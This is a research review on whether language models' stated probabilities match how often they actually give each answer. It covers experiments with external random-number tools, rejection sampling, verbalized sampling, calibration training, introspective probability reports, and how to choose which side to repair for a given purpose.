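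Random numbers would make a good first test, because models differ widely in how often they repeat the same one. In the tests by Jang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same number every time, while GPT-5.4 gave its most common number in only 11% of calls. Researchers could ask each model how often it would give its most common number, and how often the other model would give its own. A general belief that AI models have favorite numbers couldn't produce both 100% and 11%. Researchers would have to use numbers that the models hadn't read about, and check that each model also correctly names its most common number.

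An experiment that asks a model to forecast its own answers should state the temperature in the prompt. The software applies the temperature after the network has computed the token probabilities, so the network has no information about it when it produces its first token. A model with perfect knowledge of its token probabilities could still make a wrong forecast if the prompt left out the temperature.

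Models can't reliably tell their sampling temperature from their own text. Song, Lederman and colleagues had four models write a sentence and judge whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" when asked for a crazy sentence and "low" when asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no more accurately than each other's, and no better than chance.

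A model's answer frequencies should be easiest for it to forecast when the answer is a single token and the temperature is 1, because each frequency then equals a token probability that the network computes anyway. When a model reasons first, the frequencies also depend on lines of reasoning that the network hasn't computed. If models predict themselves mainly by self-simulation, reasoning models should be much worse at forecasting the answers they reach after long reasoning than the answers they give immediately.

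## Which side has to change for the two to agree?

Suppose a model states a 60% probability for an answer but gives that answer in 92% of runs. We could make the two agree by changing how the model answers, what it states, or both. When a prompt prescribes the probabilities, experiments have found that the error is in how often the model gives each answer, and using a random number generator corrects it almost completely. For other questions, the right change depends on what the numbers are used for.

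### Giving the model random numbers

Foster told six models to choose between two letters with given probabilities, such as 25% for J and 75% for the other letter. Foster used nine probabilities between 1% and 99% for the named letter and started a new conversation for each choice.

Without help, none of the models followed the probabilities reliably. When the two probabilities were unequal, Gemma 4 picked the likelier letter in all 23,040 of its immediate answers, pooled over several temperatures. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning instead favored the letter that the prompt named, choosing it in 56% of its immediate answers even when that letter's probability was 1%. Reasoning before answering didn't help, and it raised Qwen3.8's average error from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points.

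Foster then offered the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. Each model decided whether to request a number and how to use it. One correct method is to choose J if the number is below 0.25. The table shows the average error in percentage points when the models reasoned first. The last column gives the error that a perfect sampler would show by chance, which is larger for the first three models because they made fewer choices.

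| Model | Without the tool | With the tool | Perfect sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

When the probabilities were unequal, the first three models chose the less likely letter 179, 178 and 168 times in 960 decisions each. The expected count is 166, and chance typically moves it by about 11. Without the tool, Haiku and Gemini never chose the less likely letter, and Luna chose it six times.

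Jang and colleagues had tried a similar procedure with GPT-4o, but the model had to make up the random number itself, and it always gave the same answer. The procedure works when the number comes from outside the model. These models can therefore interpret a prescribed probability and use a random number to make the right choice, but they lack a source of randomness.

A record of earlier choices is a poor substitute, because models use it to fill a quota for each letter. When the probabilities were equal, five of the six models switched letters from one decision to the next 80% to 99% of the time, so an opponent could have predicted most of their moves. Gemma 4 also filled quotas when the probabilities were unequal. In 44 of its 48 sequences of ten choices, it chose a letter whose probability was one third exactly three times.

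The failure also occurs with more than two options. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models for random numbers from 15 distributions, such as the bell curve, with 1,000 separate calls for each. Ten of the models failed a statistical test on all 15. When the models wrote all 1,000 numbers in one reply, the best passed on 40% of the distributions and the median model on 7%. With so many draws, the test rejects even fairly small errors, so a failure doesn't show how far off a model was. The researchers reach the same practical conclusion, that applications needing statistical guarantees require external tools.

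A tool only helps if the model uses it. Foster also had the models play a game in which one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by not matching, so a predictable player loses money. Without the tool, models often worked out the right mix of choices but then picked a single option anyway. All 16 of the Gemma 4 replies that Foster read closely did this, and one included the line "But since I have to pick one." When the tool was available, Gemma 4 requested a number in 98% of decisions in the symmetric version of the game, but in only 7% when one player's prize for a particular match was higher.

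Foster estimated what an opponent could earn by studying a model's past choices. Against Gemma 4, Qwen3.8, Gemini and Nemotron, the opponent gained about 4% to 14% over the payoff from perfect play, even though these models had the tool. Against Haiku and Luna, the opponent made no clear gain. If we know which distribution an agent should follow, specifying it and building the random draw into the procedure is safer than leaving both to the model.

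### Accepting and rejecting coin flips

Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, use outside randomness in a less direct way. Their method, Verbalized Rejection Sampling, adapts a standard statistical procedure to written prompts. Suppose we want a coin that lands heads 30% of the time:

1. Flip a fair coin outside the model.
2. Describe the fair coin and the desired coin to the model, show it the result of the flip, and ask whether to accept or reject that result.
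3. If the model accepts, keep the result. If it rejects, flip again.

The correct probability of accepting a result x is

A(x) = P(x) / (M × Q(x))

where P is the desired probability, Q is the fair coin's probability, and M is the largest value of P/Q. In the example, P/Q is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for heads and 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 for tails, so M is 1.4. The model should accept every tail and 0.6/1.4, or about 43%, of the heads. Out of 140 flips, it would accept all 70 tails and 30 of the 70 heads, which gives 30% heads.

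Xiao and colleagues tested 101 probabilities from 0 to 1, with 100 results for each. The table shows their scores converted to the average total variation distance (TV) from a coin with the desired probability.

| Model | Asked for a result directly | Accepting or rejecting flips |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.20 | 0.05 |

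By our calculation, a perfect sampler would average about 0.03, and a model that always gave the likelier result would average 0.25.

The improvement is surprising because accepting 43% of the heads still requires the model to choose randomly. It works partly because the model has to accept every tail, which requires no randomness, so its errors on heads have less effect on the final share. If it accepted 63% of the heads instead of 43%, an error of 20 points, the final share of heads would be 39%, an error of 9 points.

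Another test on Llama helps separate the prompt's effect from the coin's. When the researchers showed the model the same flip every time, the average TV was 0.12, so the new prompt alone accounts for about two fifths of the improvement. The improvement doesn't come from correct arithmetic. Llama often left out M and calculated an acceptance probability of 0.6 instead of 0.43, but results got slightly worse when the researchers instructed it to include M.

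The method still needs a model whose decisions vary. A model that always took the likelier option would reject every head in our example and return only tails, as it would if we asked it directly. The method also needs up to two calls per result on average, and the tested version handles only two outcomes. Anyone who can flip a fair coin outside the model can also draw a random number and compare it with 0.3, which is simpler and exact.

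### Asking for several answers with probabilities

A random number generator needs a list of options before it can choose a joke or a line of dialogue. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) has the model write that list. The user requests five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke, and software can then pick one at random.

The paper traces the repetition in ordinary answers to the people whose ratings guide training. Raters tend to prefer familiar text. In 6,874 pairs of replies with equal ratings for correctness, the reply that a base model considered more probable tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness. If training rewards this preference, then among answers of equal quality

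tuned probability ∝ (base probability)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

where α is the strength of the preference for typical text and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. If α is twice β, then γ is 3, and two equally good jokes with base probabilities of 60% and 40% end up at 77% and 23%. This is the same change that a temperature of one third would produce. It can't be the only cause of sharpening, since OLMo's answers already moved away from the prescribed distributions in a training stage that used no preferences.

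According to the paper, a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, while a model asked for a distribution of jokes gives a typical range of them. Researchers tested this on poems, stories and jokes with ten models from several developers. They scored diversity by how much answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, with 100% as the maximum.

| | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
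| One answer per call | 11.4% | 22.2% | 30.0% |
| Five answers per call | 18.3% | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9% | 34.7% | 62.5% |

Asking for five answers with probabilities raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, but a plain list without probabilities provided about 60% to 90% of that gain. Writing quality fell with both kinds of list, more for small models than for large ones. Also asking for step-by-step reasoning raised quality for the large models.

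The writing tests counted all five answers equally, so they don't show whether the stated probabilities were any good. A test with simulated conversations comes closer to showing this. The model played a person whom someone was trying to persuade to donate up to $2 to charity. In one version, it wrote five possible replies with probabilities at each turn, and software picked one at random according to those probabilities. The donations resembled real people's more closely than when the model simply replied. GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small Llama model trained on such conversations.

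If software draws each answer at random using the model's stated probabilities, the results will match those probabilities, apart from chance, without any change to the model. The model's ordinary answers remain as repetitive as before, and its list of answers and probabilities may leave out answers the model would sometimes give.

### Training the model to sample

In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 instruction-tuned models on requests for one random number from a named distribution. The models had 0.6 to 27 billion parameters.

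In one comparison, two kinds of training worked about equally well. Suppose the allowed numbers are 12, 15 and 20, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the model writes one digit at a time. The first method trains the token probabilities directly, so the first digit should be 1 with probability 80%, and after a 1, the next digit should be 2 with probability 62.5%. The second method draws numbers from the distribution and trains the model to imitate them, so 12 appears in about half of the examples.

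The researchers tested the models on 12 types of distribution that were not in the training, including a biased coin and a choice among six outcomes with stated probabilities. They also tested new settings of the types used in training. The Wasserstein distance from the target, adjusted for the width of the distribution, typically fell to between a half and a quarter of its value before training. Training worked better than changing the temperature for every model except the smallest, even when the researchers chose the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results.

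Training on numbers also made other answers more varied. For requests such as naming a random city or animal, the share of distinct answers among 100 replies from Gemma 3 27B rose from 6% to 40% with the first method and to 30% with the second. The share rose for eight of the 12 models and fell for three small ones. The training helped less with exam writing. Most models placed the correct option more evenly among A, B, C and D, but seven of them produced fewer usable questions after training with the first method.

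The training also damaged some abilities. For eight of the 12 models, the untrained version had the best combined score on five tests of knowledge and reasoning. GPT-OSS 20B's combined score fell from 0.46 to 0.33 with the first method, while Qwen3 14B's rose from 0.68 to 0.72. The clearest loss was in school math. These tests always took the most likely token, so the losses come from changes to the model, not from random sampling. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short replies without reasoning may have made the models reason less.

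They recommend an ordinary random number generator when the distribution is written down. Training is more useful when nobody can list the valid answers in advance, such as when a user asks for a random city. They measured how far the models' answers were from the intended distribution but didn't ask the trained models to state distributions, so we don't know whether the training also changed what the models would state.

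### Training the model to state its confidence

Other researchers leave the answers alone as far as possible and train the statement. Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, start from sampling frequencies but aim at correctness:

1. Ask the model each of 20,000 questions 100 times and count how often it gives each answer.
2. Compare these frequencies with the correct answers, and learn what share of the answers at each frequency is right.
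3. Convert that share into one of five phrases, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence".
4. Train the model to write an answer followed by the phrase.

The second step adjusts the stated confidence to match how often such answers are correct. Suppose a model gives an answer in 90 of 100 runs, but only 65% of the answers it gives that often are correct. The model's phrase will be "high confidence", which covers 60% to 80%, although the frequency alone would call for "very high confidence". A model that learns this perfectly should in this case state less confidence than its sampling frequency suggests. Eikema and colleagues left out this correction when they trained models to hedge, so those models' phrases describe how consistently they answer.

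The table compares models trained by this method with models that were only prompted for their confidence. The comparison uses exam questions (MMLU) and questions about social situations (SocialIQA). The ranking score is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. "Confident answers" are those with high or very high confidence.

| Model and questions | Ranking score | All answers correct | Confident answers correct |
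|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B, MMLU | 0.59 → 0.69 | 63.7% → 60.1% | 64.3% → 76.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.55 → 0.74 | 61.3% → 53.2% | 64.7% → 75.9% |
| Ministral 8B, SocialIQA | 0.54 → 0.63 | 72.1% → 71.2% | 73.8% → 80.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SocialIQA | 0.55 → 0.78 | 68.5% → 65.3% | 71.2% → 83.3% |

The statements became much more informative, but the models also got more questions wrong. The paper calls the drop in accuracy small, which is fair for three of the rows but not for MMLU, where accuracy fell eight points. One likely cause is that the training data includes wrong answers labeled with low confidence, so the model is also trained to give wrong answers. In a further test on an older, smaller model, adding up to two wrong answers per question raised the ranking score from 0.72 to 0.75 but cut accuracy from 53% to 45%.

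### Training the model to report its own probabilities

*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) trained models to report what happens inside their own networks. Some of the questions are about token probabilities. One asks what probability the model assigned, at a particular word earlier in the conversation, to the token that came next. Others ask for the entropy of the token probabilities at that word, or for the most likely token other than the one that followed.

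Some words nearly always have a predictable successor, so a model could often guess the answer from the word alone. Geiping therefore compared the model with a lookup table that gives the most common answer for each word and question. The table below shows the results for LFM2.5-8B, with ranges covering two stages of training.

| What the model reports | Lookup table correct | Trained model correct | Trained model correct where the lookup table is wrong |
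|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the token that came next | 26% | about 36% | 25–26% |
| Entropy | 22% | 51–54% | 46–52% |
| Most likely other token | 14% | 65–68% | 65–68% |

The reported probability had to match the true one to the nearest whole percent, so a report of 46% counted as wrong if the true figure was 47%. The reports could therefore have been close despite the low score.

Training can also make the reports out of date, as it did for some of the models trained by Blandfort and Pawar. Geiping avoided this by taking the correct answer from the calculation used in each training step. For items whose correct answer changed during training, the model mostly gave the new answer.

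A lookup table is a weak comparison, though, because another model reading the same text could also estimate how predictable the next word was. A stricter test keeps the text the same while the network's internal state changes. Geiping could do this for reports about which specialized part of the network had processed a word, since tiny rounding differences sometimes change which part is chosen. The model's reports were informative in general, but in these cases they didn't reliably match which of the two nearly tied parts had been chosen.

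The new skill also didn't transfer to related tasks. On a self-prediction test based on *Looking Inward*, the model scored 41% before it was trained on questions about token probabilities and 38% to 43% afterward. On trivia questions, its calibration error fell from 20 points to between 16 and 18, but its accuracy also fell, from 69% before training to 49% after the first stage of training and 63% after the second.

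Even so, this is close to the training a model would need to state its sampling frequencies accurately. For single-token answers at a temperature of 1, a model that could report all its token probabilities just before answering would be stating how often it gives each answer. This wouldn't work for answers reached after long reasoning.

### Training both sides to agree

In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for training models to be consistent with themselves. Ordinary training scores one reply at a time. A reply of "Paris" and a statement that Paris has a probability of 60% may each be fine alone. A mismatch between the stated probability and how often the model answers "Paris" appears only when we compare the statement with many replies.

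They propose adding a term to the usual training objective:

maximize L + λ × (average consistency score)

L is the usual goal, such as matching good replies, and λ sets how much consistency counts. The consistency score can compare any set of replies. For our question, it could be the negative of the TV between the stated and sampled distributions. If the stated distribution is 60/30/10 and the sampled one is 92/7/1, the score would be −0.32. Perfect agreement would score 0.

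Pres and colleagues distinguish *self-description*, which changes the description to fit the behavior, from *self-alignment*, which changes the behavior to fit the description. In our example, self-description would move the stated probabilities toward 92/7/1, and self-alignment would move the answer frequencies toward 60/30/10. The consistency score is the same in both cases, so whoever designs the training has to choose whether to hold the description or the behavior fixed.

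The usual goal has to stay in the formula because agreement alone is easy to achieve. A model that answers "Paris" to every question and states a probability of 100% is perfectly consistent. Training could also produce agreement in a less extreme way that is harder to notice, by making a model repeat one answer even more often and state a higher probability for it. This would mislead anyone who takes that probability as the chance of being correct.

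### Which repair suits which purpose?

An agent that selects tax returns to audit must select them with the intended probabilities, so its sampling has to change. The best fix is to have the software draw the random number. If the agent chooses the probabilities itself, it can write them down before the draw, and its choices will match the record over many decisions.

Models that simulate survey respondents also need to give more varied answers. Researchers can draw answers from a stated distribution, vary the prompt, or mix the stated distribution with the token probabilities. For open-ended replies, they can ask for several candidate replies at a time or train the model to sample. They should still compare the results with real people's answers, since a model can sample perfectly from a distribution that misrepresents public opinion.

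A reader who wants to know whether an answer is right needs a more accurate stated probability. Changing how often the model gives each answer could do harm because, as in the earlier coin example, a model that gives its best answer less often to match its probabilities is also right less often. If a model correctly gives its best diagnosis a 60% chance, it should keep naming that diagnosis and state the 60%.

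When someone needs to know how often a model will do something, such as a company checking how often its customer service agent breaks a rule, the model's stated probability should forecast its sampling frequency. If the two disagree, the stated probability has to change, because it is meant to describe the behavior. Training might eventually make these forecasts reliable. For now, it is safer to run the model many times and count, and a model can summarize the results if it sees them.
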